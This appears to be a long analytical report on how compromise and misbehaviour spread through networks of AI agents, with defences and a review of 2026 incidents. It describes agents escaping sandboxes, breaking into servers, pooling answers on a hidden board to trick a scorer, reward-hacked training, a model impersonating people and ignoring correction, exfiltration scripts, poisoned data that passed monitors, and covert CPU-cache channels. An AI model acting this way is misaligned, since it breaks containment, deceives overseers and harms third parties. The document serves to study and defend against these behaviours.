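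If a worker is compromised first, it has to compromise the coordinator before any other agent is at risk. The expected number of compromised agents is then 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 18 × 0.15), or about 1.6. If the coordinator is compromised first, the expected number is 1 + 19 × 0.15 = 3.85.

Hubs matter even more in large networks, because a compromise that follows links is likely to arrive at an agent with many of them. Take 1,000 agents with four links each on average, and a 10% chance that a compromise crosses any one link. If the links are random, the branching ratio is 0.4. Now give 950 of the agents two links each and the other 50 agents 42 links each, which is still four on average. The hubs hold 52.5% of all link ends, so a compromise that crosses a link has a 52.5% chance of reaching a hub, which has 41 other links. Otherwise it reaches an agent with only one other link. The average number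 of onward links is

0.525 × 41 + 0.475 × 1 = 22

After the first step, the branching ratio is therefore 2.2 instead of 0.4, with the same number of agents and links.

A shared memory store can be a worse hub than a coordinator, because a coordinator may reject a strange note, while an ordinary store returns it to any agent that looks it up. If all 20 agents in the team read every note in one store, each can reach 19 others, and the branching ratio is 19 × 0.15 = 2.85.

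Hubs are also a good place to put defences. If the coordinator's chance of being fooled in the 20-agent team fell from 15% to 1%, a compromised worker would reach only 1.04 agents on average, counting itself. Removing the coordinator is less attractive. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a central planner as a bottleneck and a single point of failure, but note that it keeps the team's work consistent. Without one, the agents need a way to agree even when a few of them are faulty or dishonest.

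### Copies of one model

The formula treats attempts to persuade agents as independent. This is a poor assumption when the agents are copies of one model, because a message that fools one copy will probably fool others.

In an extreme case, 15% of an attacker's messages would persuade every copy and the other 85% would persuade none, so the average *p* would still be 0.15. In the fleet with *c′* = 3, which looked safe, most attacks would achieve almost nothing. But a message that works would raise *p* to 1 and β_eff to 0.3 + 3 × 1 = 3.3, enough to compromise about 96% of the fleet. A single message has about a 14% chance of doing this, and an attacker who could test messages on their own copy of the model would succeed much more often.

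Real fleets fall somewhere between this case and complete independence, since copies of a model have different instructions and contexts. Most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were copies of one model, but they also had similar tasks and the same false belief, so we can't tell from the incident how much the shared model mattered.

Copies of an agent can also fail together without any contact. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which each agent's own mistakes cause 0.15 units of harm on average. In 3% of periods, a fault in the shared model, such as a bad update, adds 1 unit to every agent's harm. The expected harm per agent is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. The worst 5% of periods include the 3% with the fault, so the average harm per agent in those periods is 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75. Adding more agents averages out their separate mistakes but does not reduce the extra 0.6.

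### Fewer links and separate groups

The most direct remedy is to let agents contact only the agents they need. This lowers *c′* but lengthens the route information has to take. In a random network of *N* agents, the typical number of steps between two of them is roughly ln *N* / ln *c′*. For 1,000 agents, cutting *c′* from 8 to 3 raises this from about 3.3 steps to 6.3, and information can be lost at each step when an agent summarizes it. Designers can limit this loss by choosing which links to cut, as long as they know in advance which agents will need to communicate.

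Operators can also divide a fleet into groups that have no contact with each other. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a fleet with a branching ratio of 2, in which a large outbreak reached about 80% of the agents. With four separate groups, it reached 20% of the fleet, and with sixteen, 5%. These figures assume the branching ratio stays at 2 inside each group.

The limit applies only to an outbreak that starts in one place. If a researcher agent in every group reads the same poisoned web page, every group can have its own outbreak. The separation must also cover both layers. If a company gives each group its own keys and test machines but lets all the agents message each other, dividing them into groups gives no protection when *c′p* is above 1.

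Agents cooperate much less when they are split into separate groups. Splitting a team of 20 agents with one memory store into four groups of five, each with its own store, cuts the number of arrows from one agent to another from 380 to 80. One group may then spend hours on a bug that another has already solved. Giving each group a person or a heavily restricted agent to pass on selected findings would restore some of the cooperation, but it would also create a new hub.

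### Proof of who sent a message

In many systems, an agent can claim to be somebody else. If agents sign their messages cryptographically, the coder can't pose as the coordinator. But signatures don't help if the coordinator itself has been fooled, because its wrong messages will still have valid signatures.

Nagaraj and Lee recommend two measures that would lower *p* directly. Provenance lets an agent distinguish instructions given by its principal (the person or organisation it works for) from text that arrived through another agent. Authority binding stops another agent's request from carrying the principal's permissions. If the coder claimed that a manager had approved an emergency change, the reviewer would have to find that approval in a record the coder can't edit. This slows the team down because agents can no longer delegate authority to each other informally. In a real emergency,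 the reviewer might have to wait for a person.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that authentication could also help agents collude, because they could use the same system of keys to prove their identities to each other in hidden messages. OpenAI's agents did part of this when some of them began to sign their posts.

### Quarantine and rate limits

When an operator suspects that an agent is compromised, they can cut all its links. The quarantine should include the notes the agent has written and any tools it may have altered. How much work this disrupts depends on how often the suspicion is wrong and which agent is isolated. Isolating one of many research agents by mistake wastes a little work, but isolating the coordinator stops all the agents.

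Jing and colleagues describe several systems in which a separate agent inspects the others' messages and decides which to block. That agent is another hub, however, and an attacker who manipulates it can stop the whole defence from detecting attacks.

Limiting how often agents can send messages can also give people time to quarantine compromised agents. Suppose the branching ratio is 1.5 and a person needs 30 minutes to respond to an alert. If a compromised agent passes the fault on within a minute, the fault can spread for 30 rounds before anyone responds, enough to reach nearly every agent it could ever reach. If agents can send messages only once every ten minutes, it spreads for three rounds and reaches about 8 agents on average (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + 1.5³).

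The limit would delay honest messages just as much. The coordinator would need a higher limit than the other agents to do its job, even though it could also spread a fault most widely. Limiting messages doesn't slow the spread through shared tools or credentials. A fast quarantine also can't reverse an action such as deleting a company's main database. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that an operator has to remove the permission for such actions beforehand or restrict how many agents hold it.

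### Mixing models

Running different models would make it less likely that one fault affects every agent. But it would also require more testing, cause more misunderstandings between agents and, for some jobs, mean using a model weaker than the best available. An attacker may also be able to combine the weaknesses of different models, as in the experiment with Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2.

Mixing models may help less against persuasion than against technical attacks. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a technical attack targets one implementation and often fails on another, whereas a false pretext is written for a task. A claim that the manager has approved an emergency change, for example, might work on any model that reviews code. They regard this as an open question.

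Even agents with nothing in common could fail together if they follow each other more closely under pressure. Nagaraj and Lee show this with a fleet whose agents make mistakes independently. In 3% of periods, conditions are bad and the agents rely much more on what the others are doing, so one agent's mistakes lead to more mistakes by others. Average harm is about 0.29 in the worst 5% of periods, compared with 0.17 overall.

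Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that nobody has tested whether agents become more deferential under pressure. In the experiment by Hansen and Lee, agents without special instructions followed their own information 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for human professionals. This suggests that agents defer to others less than people do in ordinary conditions. Agents told to maximise profit started to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, so an operator's instructions probably also affect how much agents defer.

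### Networks that no single organisation controls

Most of these remedies require someone who can see the whole network and change it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when agents from different organisations interact, and distinguish three situations by how much common governance the agents can rely on.

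| Situation | Who governs the agents | What one company can do about a compromised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | Isolate it and repair whatever it affected |
| Federated governance | Several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules | Isolate its own agents, and rely on the shared rules for the others |
| Open environment | No central authority | Protect its own agents and refuse contact with others |

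The software company is in the first row as long as its four agents talk only to each other. It leaves that row when the researcher starts asking a library maker's support agent about bugs. The company still controls part of *c′* and *p*, because it decides which outside agents the researcher may contact and what the researcher may do with their answers. But it can't count the support agent's other links or know who else has been writing to that agent.

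Reid and colleagues argue that failures can then arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. They also expect the organisations' differing incentives to cause new failures. The library maker might prefer not to announce that an attacker has fooled its support agent. If the software company finds out, it can block the agent, but only the library maker can shut it down or warn the other customers who have been taking its advice.

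## The case for changing how the models behave

If another company's support agent starts giving bad advice, the software company can only block it. The developer of the agent's model can repair it, because a change to the model reaches every copy, whoever runs it. That is one reason to build protection into how the model behaves, so that an agent that finds a gap in the safeguards doesn't exploit it.

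The main argument is that security has to withstand many agents looking for gaps. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that better security alone won't prevent another incident like July's, because agents with the same motivations will "try their hardest to find holes in your security". OpenAI similarly warned that a group of agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment.

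In a hypothetical network of 20,000 agents, each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox if it looks for one. If they all look, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If training leaves only 200 agents willing to look, that chance falls to about 2%, with no change to the sandbox. But if the sandbox is weaker and each of those 200 agents has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 87%. Training agents not to look therefore helps most when the sandbox is already good.

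The model's behaviour also matters when the other defences have to let something through. A credential broker lets the coder submit changes because that is the coder's job, and the planner can't use a label to determine whether a statement is true. How an agent uses a permission it legitimately holds depends largely on the model.

### Why agents with separate tasks pool their answers

Coordinated gaming is reward hacking in which several agents cooperate to raise their scores in ways the designers didn't intend. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents a case that its investigators believe was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. They found about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents apparently had a timed task of looking things up on the web, with permission to read but not write. They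 found a way to write anyway, asked each other for answers and pooled the results. The investigators could see only the posts, not the agents' reasoning, so their account of the motives is a best guess.

An agent in such tests can usually help with another agent's task without hurting its own score, because one agent's pass doesn't lower another's. And if the same program scores every agent, a trick that earns a false pass from it is useful to all of them.

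Suppose two agents are stuck on different tasks, and each has a 10% chance of finding a trick that would work for both. Each agent can post what it finds or keep quiet. Posting uses up some of an agent's budget, which lowers its chance of passing by 2 percentage points. If both post, there is a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance that at least one finds the trick and both can use it, so each agent has a 17% chance of passing after the 2-point reduction. The table shows each agent's chance of passing.

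| | B posts | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **A posts** | A 17%, B 17% | A 8%, B 19% |
| **A keeps quiet** | A 19%, B 8% | A 10%, B 10% |

Both agents do better if both post than if neither does, and the advantage grows with the size of the group. Ten agents that share what they find have a 65% chance of getting the trick, and fifty have a 99.5% chance, without accounting for what an agent gives up by posting.

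However, each agent does best by reading the other's posts and writing none of its own. If every agent cared only about its own score, they would all free-ride and the board would be empty. Agents post anyway partly because they have to post a question to get a reply, which the table leaves out. Their training is probably another reason.

Agents also gain more from others' help when they are stuck. An agent with a 95% chance of solving its task honestly can gain at most 5 percentage points from any help. The activity in July fits this pattern. Wijk and colleagues found that agents spent the board's first hours mostly working together on valid solutions, and that some agents with identical tasks formed what they called "exact task teams". By 10 July, most messages were about ways to trick the scorer. A general cheat would have helped every stuck agent, whereas an honest solution to one task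 seldom helps with another.

### Unsolved tasks and large budgets

OpenAI blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

The evidence on impossible tasks is striking. No model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, which is 22% of them, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this set. Relative to its numbers, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

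(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task may be very hard rather than impossible. It can be hard to tell whether a software flaw is exploitable, and ExploitGym's developers didn't mean to include any that aren't. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* puts the share of impossible tasks at roughly a third, which is higher than OpenAI's figure for unsolved tasks. The exact proportion matters less than the fact that agents that couldn't finish a task, unlike those that succeeded, had a reason to keep looking.

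OpenAI called the research model behind most of the attack the "highly-persistent internal model". During the tests, the company gave agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than any it offers customers, and participation in the board rose with the budget. OpenAI treats this as evidence that persistence can amplify bad behaviour.

That reading is reasonable, but a longer search would turn up more even if the model's disposition never changed. An agent with a 1% chance of noticing the board in each hour of work has about a 10% chance of noticing it within ten hours and a 63% chance within a hundred. A study would have to compare agents that had all found the board, and check whether those with larger budgets joined more readily, to show that persistence itself makes agents more willing to break rules.

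### Habits learned in training

A model's training affects how it behaves in a test. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at many tasks and adjusts the model to repeat whatever scored well, even if that was cheating.

OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training and found that the scorer had rewarded agents for using access they were not meant to have. One of these agents had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs, but it found a flaw that gave it access to the library itself and copied the answer. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, although its interface had no way to set one. It found that its browser had far more privileges than it should have had and used them to change the time.

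Tasks like the second one are hard to eliminate. On 8 May, four days before the first note asking for a file appeared in Artifactory, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that needed files from Google Drive, but it had no internet access to fetch them. The agent tried to break into Artifactory to get online. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. It says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that at this scale it is difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

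This kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The company also points out that users often want a model to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide which ones training should discourage.

Communication between agents seems to have developed in a similar way. In a fraction of training samples, OpenAI gives agents a tool for delegating work and talking to each other. In most of the others, it intends agents to be isolated. But some of these isolated agents left notes in shared systems, often as a memory aid or to test how something worked, and agents that found the notes inferred that others were present. Training then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI believes it began as a generalisation from the approved tool, since agents had learned that working with others is useful.

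During the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. This helps explain why the agents in July didn't behave like free riders. They had learned in training that messages were worth sending, and the research model had trained while the first board was open.

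These findings are the strongest July evidence for changing how the models behave, but they rest on OpenAI's own retrospective interpretation of its models' reasoning. A rise in bad behaviour during a training run also doesn't prove that the rewards caused it, because the model became more capable at the same time and may have noticed more opportunities to misbehave. The two cheats that were rewarded do at least show that training reinforced some bad behaviour.

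### The system prompt result

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while it works on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of the lighter, generic prompts that researchers use. OpenAI's production prompts for Codex encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. (The report calls the harness ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another.)

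This is a very large effect for a change that doesn't alter the model's weights. It suggests that the attacks didn't come from a fixed drive, and that a model which breaks into servers under one set of instructions may mostly refrain under another. It is weaker evidence about whether further training would help, since nobody retrained the model for this comparison.

There are good reasons not to lean on the figure too heavily:

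- OpenAI gave a ratio, which leaves open how much risk remains. If 10% of agents attacked infrastructure under the light prompt, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.1%, or 20 agents in a fleet of 20,000.
- The harness and the prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them did the work.
- OpenAI wrote the test after the incident, to measure behaviour it already knew about. A new kind of shortcut might not respond to the same wording.
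- Later text can override a system prompt, and on the board hundreds of other agents were supplying later text.

The remaining 20 agents would matter out of proportion to their number, because in July one agent's find became available to all the others within minutes. The result also may not hold in capability tests, where the trouble began, because OpenAI deliberately removes some safeguards for them. Those tests need strong containment however well the production prompt works.

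Monitoring can catch some of what instructions and training miss. Some monitors use a second model to read an agent's reasoning, and others check proposed actions before they run. OpenAI ran an action checker called auto-review on some of the July transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. However, this test replayed a known incident, and monitors that read an agent's written reasoning depend on that reasoning being honest.

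### Broken tasks, a shared credential and a writable service

According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), industry critics argue that many of the recent incidents resulted from security lapses by the companies. On this reading, the agents behaved roughly as one should expect of software built to complete tasks, and the fault lay in their environment. OpenAI gave them tasks that nobody had ever solved, gave many of them the same credential, and connected them all to a writable service that was not designed to keep users apart.

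Much of the evidence above fits this reading just as well. The board's discussions were overwhelmingly about unsolved tasks, so better tasks would have removed most agents' reason to be there. The effect of the system prompt also shows how much the agents' behavior depends on the set-up. Repairing a test environment costs less than retraining a model and is much easier to check.

But the repairs can't be complete, because OpenAI can't guarantee that every training task has a solution, and customers will often set impossible tasks without knowing it. Someone who asks for a file that no longer exists wants the agent to report that the file is gone. An agent that breaks into a server to look for it has misbehaved, even though the request was impossible to fulfill.

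The two explanations also overlap, because a model's training environment helps shape how it behaves later. When a faulty task rewarded an agent for a break-in, the model learned the habit. Repairing that task before the next training run would change how the next model behaves. Critics who want better test environments and developers who want better-behaved models should therefore agree on fixing the training environment, even if they disagree about what to do with a model that has already learned the habit.

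### An impossible task set on purpose

In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave AI agents an impossible task in an experiment. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the agents had to retrieve the official answers to problems that don't exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Their instructions repeatedly told them never to stop or give up, but nobody told them to break into anything or impersonate anyone.

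Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events that month in which the agents probed its real website and impersonated its staff, but accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* notes that Epoch AI hasn't independently verified this.

After the first event, the two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. Some agents recognised the copy and got back to the original. Others used a shared package cache as a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had done in July. On a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, one agent posted a way to bypass a restriction, and another used it to obtain credentials and finish the task.

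If Trajectory Labs named the model correctly, this behaviour isn't limited to one company's unreleased research model. TecnoAndroid reports that the agents were running with the safeguards built into the model's public interface, which weakens the idea that it happens only when a developer has turned them off.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about the cause. The agents had an impossible task, orders to persist, internet access and a shared cache, and without a comparison group on solvable tasks there is no way to tell how much each contributed. The orders are a particular problem because an agent that keeps going after someone has repeatedly told it never to stop is, in one respect, following instructions. The experimenters' precautions were also poor. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admitted errors, including its failure to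 ask Epoch AI for permission beforehand. Trajectory Labs has since suspended its tests.

### Different models in similar surroundings

If conduct matters, different models should behave differently in the same surroundings. Anthropic's Siren study of November 2026 ran several Claude models in sandboxes ranging from light restrictions on a process to small virtual machines. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) gives a second-hand account of the study. The figure in the headline counts agents that reached outside their sandbox, which is a little misleading because few of the newer models' agents went on to misuse what they found. Two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, misused what they found far more often. Explicit guardrails prevented most attempts to get out.

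The gap between older and newer models fits the case for changing how models behave. But Anthropic was testing its own models, and the newer ones may have differed in ways other than their willingness to misuse access. For example, they would also look better behaved if they recognised tests more often. Like OpenAI's system prompt result, the effect of the guardrails shows that instructions can change behaviour a lot without retraining.

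Mythos 5 also provides the clearest example of instructions failing. Last summer the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked it to break into a simulated network and retrieve some data. When its first efforts failed, the model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Anthropic's review found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", the Associated Press reports. Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people didn't reliably stop it.

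The system prompt may have worked so much better than this correction because it shaped behaviour from the beginning of the run, whereas the correction came in the middle of an attack. If so, operators shouldn't count on persuading an agent to stop an attack, and should keep a way to stop it from outside. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take destructive actions of this kind.

### When training has side effects

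On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent whose context had been reset had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times. The agent never ran the scripts and sent no email. OpenAI said it was uncertain of the cause, but that the behaviour might come from training meant to make models resist prompt injection.

If that suspicion is right, training meant to prevent data theft led a model to prepare a theft, though it isn't obvious how. Such training has to show a model many examples of hostile instructions, and an agent that had just lost its task may have reproduced something it learned from them. This is only a guess, and the cause may have nothing to do with prompt injection.

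The case shows why it is hard to fix a model's behaviour with confidence. An engineer can add a destination to a firewall's blocklist without changing how the firewall treats other traffic, but training adjusts the numbers that produce all of a model's behaviour. A change made for one purpose can therefore have effects elsewhere, and developers may discover them only when something strange happens. Even then, as here, they may not be able to say what caused it. The confidentiality rule from information-flow control would have stopped this particular email even if nobody knew why the agent wrote the script.

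Screening the training data doesn't fully solve the problem either. Cross describes an October experiment in which Anthropic had Claude agents write training sets meant to make small research models misbehave. In every run, the sets passed the monitors that check such data, mainly because the agents had presented the harmful material as fiction and role-play.

Another kind of attack works even on a well-intentioned agent. Cross recounts that in February, Anthropic's own testers got an agent to hand over cloud credentials in nearly every attempt by putting the request among the user's routine instructions. The agent was trying to help someone it had every reason to treat as its user, not looking for a gap to exploit. Training it to be more suspicious of users would make it worse at ordinary work.

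### How to test the two explanations

An experiment could separate the effects of the model from those of its surroundings by running the same models on solvable and unsolvable tasks, with and without a shared channel. The two explanations imply different results in most of the four conditions.

| Task | Shared channel | If the surroundings are mainly at fault | If the model's habits are mainly at fault |
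|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | No | Almost no forbidden actions | Some agents take shortcuts anyway |
| Solvable | Yes | Almost no forbidden actions | Agents look for others and pool answers |
| Unsolvable | No | Some probing, then most agents report failure | Agents probe until their budgets run out |
| Unsolvable | Yes | Many forbidden actions | Many forbidden actions |

Most of the July activity and the Trajectory Labs experiment belong in the last row, where the two sides' predictions are the same, so both sides can claim those events as support. The web-lookup agents on the German wiki may belong in the second row, but only if they could have found the answers to their questions by permitted means. If they do belong there, that would count against blaming the surroundings alone.

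To make the pairs comparable, researchers could take a task that models can solve and make a second version that differs only in having the software flaw repaired. Every agent should have the same budget, because a larger one gives it more time to misbehave. Researchers could also run a version of the model from early in training alongside the final one, to measure how much training added in each condition. They should run all of these tests in a sealed environment, and Trajectory Labs now recommends strict isolation for such tests even when they are unrelated to security.

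The experiment would also have to be large. If one agent in 1,000 takes a forbidden action, researchers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. When agents share a channel, the runs aren't independent, because one persuasive post can change what hundreds of others do. The 1,200 agents on the main board in July are closer to one observation than to 1,200, so a proper comparison would need many separate boards, each with its own group of agents.

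## Can agents on shared infrastructure be fully separated?

An experiment that compares separate groups of agents only works if the groups are actually separate. Since the incidents of 2026, people in AI and computer security have disagreed about whether anyone can guarantee that separation. Some think the failures were mistakes that good engineering prevents. Others think that any useful environment shares something with the outside world or with other agents, and that a capable agent will find a way to exploit it.

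### Bad sandboxes or a limit of sandboxing

The security researcher Thomas Ptacek took the first view in July. Willison (2026) quotes his argument that a freely available model from 2025, with hacking tools built around it, could have escaped in much the same way. Ptacek called the escape "only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes".

The chief executive of Coder, a software company, similarly argued in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that many sandboxes are badly built and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. He also recommended a scale, published in March 2026, that scores each of seven layers of a sandbox from 0 (no enforcement) to 4. This would help buyers, who have had no good way to compare products. But the scale rates each sandbox separately, and two sandboxes with top scores can still share a processor.

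The security company Trail of Bits tested whether the model GPT 5.6-Cyber could break out of an ordinary virtual machine. It succeeded often enough to convince the tester that such machines can't contain an agent skilled at hacking. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the explanation that there is "simply too much attack surface". Even a harmless feature like a display gives an agent more code to attack.

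James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed Guillotine with Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali. It is a hypervisor (a program that runs virtual machines) for powerful AI models. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Guillotine would have no network connection, would enforce its limits in hardware, and would include fail-safes like those of a nuclear power plant. This is also an engineering solution, but it would require much more than better configuration. Mickens told Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that only a year earlier, some people had dismissed his work on stronger sandboxes as science fiction.

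In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a position between the two. They agree that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known controls would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't consider agent security solved, because more capable agents will need better controls. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This somewhat weakens the first view, since failures that good engineering would prevent will continue if companies neglect it.

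Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a mistake. Leaving a known flaw unpatched clearly counts. If an agent finds a flaw nobody knew about, the operator could not have patched it, though one can still blame the operator for relying on a single service to have no flaws.

### Matthew Green's essay

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up the dispute at the end of September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments, and his account of the year contains evidence for both sides.

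He criticizes OpenAI's security team for responding slowly to the message board and for rebuilding Artifactory without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Existing methods would have dealt with both problems.

But Green also points out that the agents combined several previously unknown flaws to get onto the internet, and two more to obtain credentials at Hugging Face. When he wrote, outside investigators were still finding traces of agents on public websites, and OpenAI had just paused training again because another agent had reached an outside chatbot on 20 September.

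One of Green's arguments applies to agents in ordinary use. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine. An agent version would need text that hijacks an agent and an agent that carries the text to the next one. Isolated agents had already left each other instructions in a shared package cache that changed what the recipients did. OpenAI's alignment researchers have found that models will pass on planted instructions that copy themselves, although Green knew of no case outside tests. Personal agents could pass the same kind of text through email, Slack or shared documents.

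This argument is strong for personal agents, because their purpose is to read their owners' email. Even if their sandboxes worked perfectly, the text would still reach them. The argument is weaker for training and testing, where agents usually don't need a shared inbox. Complete separation is therefore realistic only where operators want no interaction between agents.

### The cases of 2026 by cause

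| Case | How agents reached something they shouldn't | Which view it supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Unknown flaws in a package service they were allowed to use | Both |
| Anthropic and Irregular | The test machines were online by mistake | Good engineering is enough |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A misconfiguration in a newly hardened environment | Mostly that good engineering is enough |
| Coding tools, July | Trusted programs ran files the agents had written | Useful environments always share something |
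| UK AI Security Institute | The testers gave them internet access on purpose | Neither |

The breaches by Anthropic's Claude are the clearest support for the first view. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Four hit the same organisation, so there were three breaches. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. In *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration at Irregular, the contractor running the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies.

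Claude therefore had no sandbox to escape from. It got into the organisations by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and picked one because the company's name happened to match a fictional name in the test. In the worst case, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site for Python packages. Fifteen real systems ran it before automated scanners had it removed about an hour later.

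Checking the network connection before each run would have prevented all three breaches, and Anthropic has promised to do this in future. But the open connection doesn't fully explain what happened, because in one incident, Miner notes, Claude eventually recognised that a system was real and didn't stop.

A misconfiguration at Irregular also let OpenAI's models reach the public internet during hacking tests that were meant to be offline, according to OpenAI. Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during cybersecurity experiments. Its author, a technology law scholar, argues that the AI companies shouldn't be surprised, because software with a fixed goal and no specified limits will try every available option.

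The UK AI Security Institute's case was different because no barrier failed. The institute had turned on internet access so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Some agents invented online identities to gain access to real people and companies. The case is evidence of what agents may do once they are online, but not of whether a sandbox would have held. The 8% isn't comparable with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, because the institute counted a wider range of actions and ran different tests.

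The failure on 20 September is harder to classify. OpenAI had replaced live internet access in training with stored web pages. An agent got out through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites. OpenAI could correct this one mistake, but it had spent two months hardening the environment and had every reason to check it carefully. If a well-funded team keeps making new mistakes under those conditions, operators should plan for mistakes.

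The second view gets better support from a set of flaws that Pillar Security published in July. They affected Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and two Google tools, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. As Miner explains, the agents stayed inside their sandboxes and wrote files that a trusted program outside later ran. Vendors can fix each flaw, and Cursor has fixed the one in its product. But people use coding agents to write files that other programs will run, so some version of this route will exist in any coding tool.

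### What OpenAI's agents found in October

OpenAI then had its own models attack its research environment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes teams of agents that tried to reach the internet, cross internal security boundaries and communicate with agents in other sandboxes. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, the agents worked on sealed copies of the environment and used hundreds of billions of tokens. They also had the environment's source code and configuration, and documents about possible weaknesses, which few attackers would have.

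OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws and ways out of virtual machines. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is a good result, but it doesn't rule out routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would have caught. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few connected services for metrics, logging and authentication, and that the agents found flaws that gave limited internet access in "almost every one". The company says it has since patched software and tightened the network limits.

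OpenAI's communication test is the most direct evidence on whether agents can be separated. OpenAI put agents in separate microVMs on the same host, with no network between them and no shared files they could write to. When asked to exchange made-up secrets, the agents did so through the processor hardware they shared, without breaking out of the virtual machines. They also found channels through shared storage, competition for processor time, and a store of security certificates. The certificate store was in the offline copy of the web, which OpenAI had built to close a different route.

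Several things limit what follows from this:

- In most of these tests, OpenAI pointed the agents to the channel or gave them a protocol for using it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* says the agents found the technique on their own, which seems to overstate the result.
- Both agents were trying to communicate. The test doesn't show that one agent could steal from a neighbour that wasn't cooperating.
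- Most of the channels were slow and hard for the models to exploit.

The underlying weakness was also not new. In 2017, researchers presented a channel of this kind between two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud that was fast enough to carry a remote login session. So although most of what OpenAI's agents achieved was slow, better attackers may achieve faster channels. The tests show that separate virtual machines on one host are not completely separate, but not that agents would look for such a channel without being asked. The agents in July did, however, make some effort to find each other through a much easier channel.

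### How much a slow channel can carry

The harm a covert channel can do depends largely on its capacity, the number of bits it can reliably carry per second. The table shows how long different amounts of data take to send.

| Capacity | One-bit signal | 256-bit key | 100-character message | One gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits per second | 100 seconds | 7 hours | 22 hours | 25,000 years |
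| 1 bit per second | 1 second | 4 minutes | 13 minutes | 250 years |
| 10,000 bits per second | Almost instant | 0.03 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 9 days |

A channel too slow for stealing a company's source code can still be fast enough to steal the key to the code repository. An agent elsewhere with an ordinary connection could then use the key to download the code. The capacity of a channel therefore doesn't limit the damage when the channel carries a credential.

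Operators can keep keys out of the sandbox, as a credential broker does, or make them expire quickly. If a 256-bit key lasts an hour and the channel carries 0.01 bits per second, only 36 bits arrive before the key expires, and the other 220 are far too many to guess.

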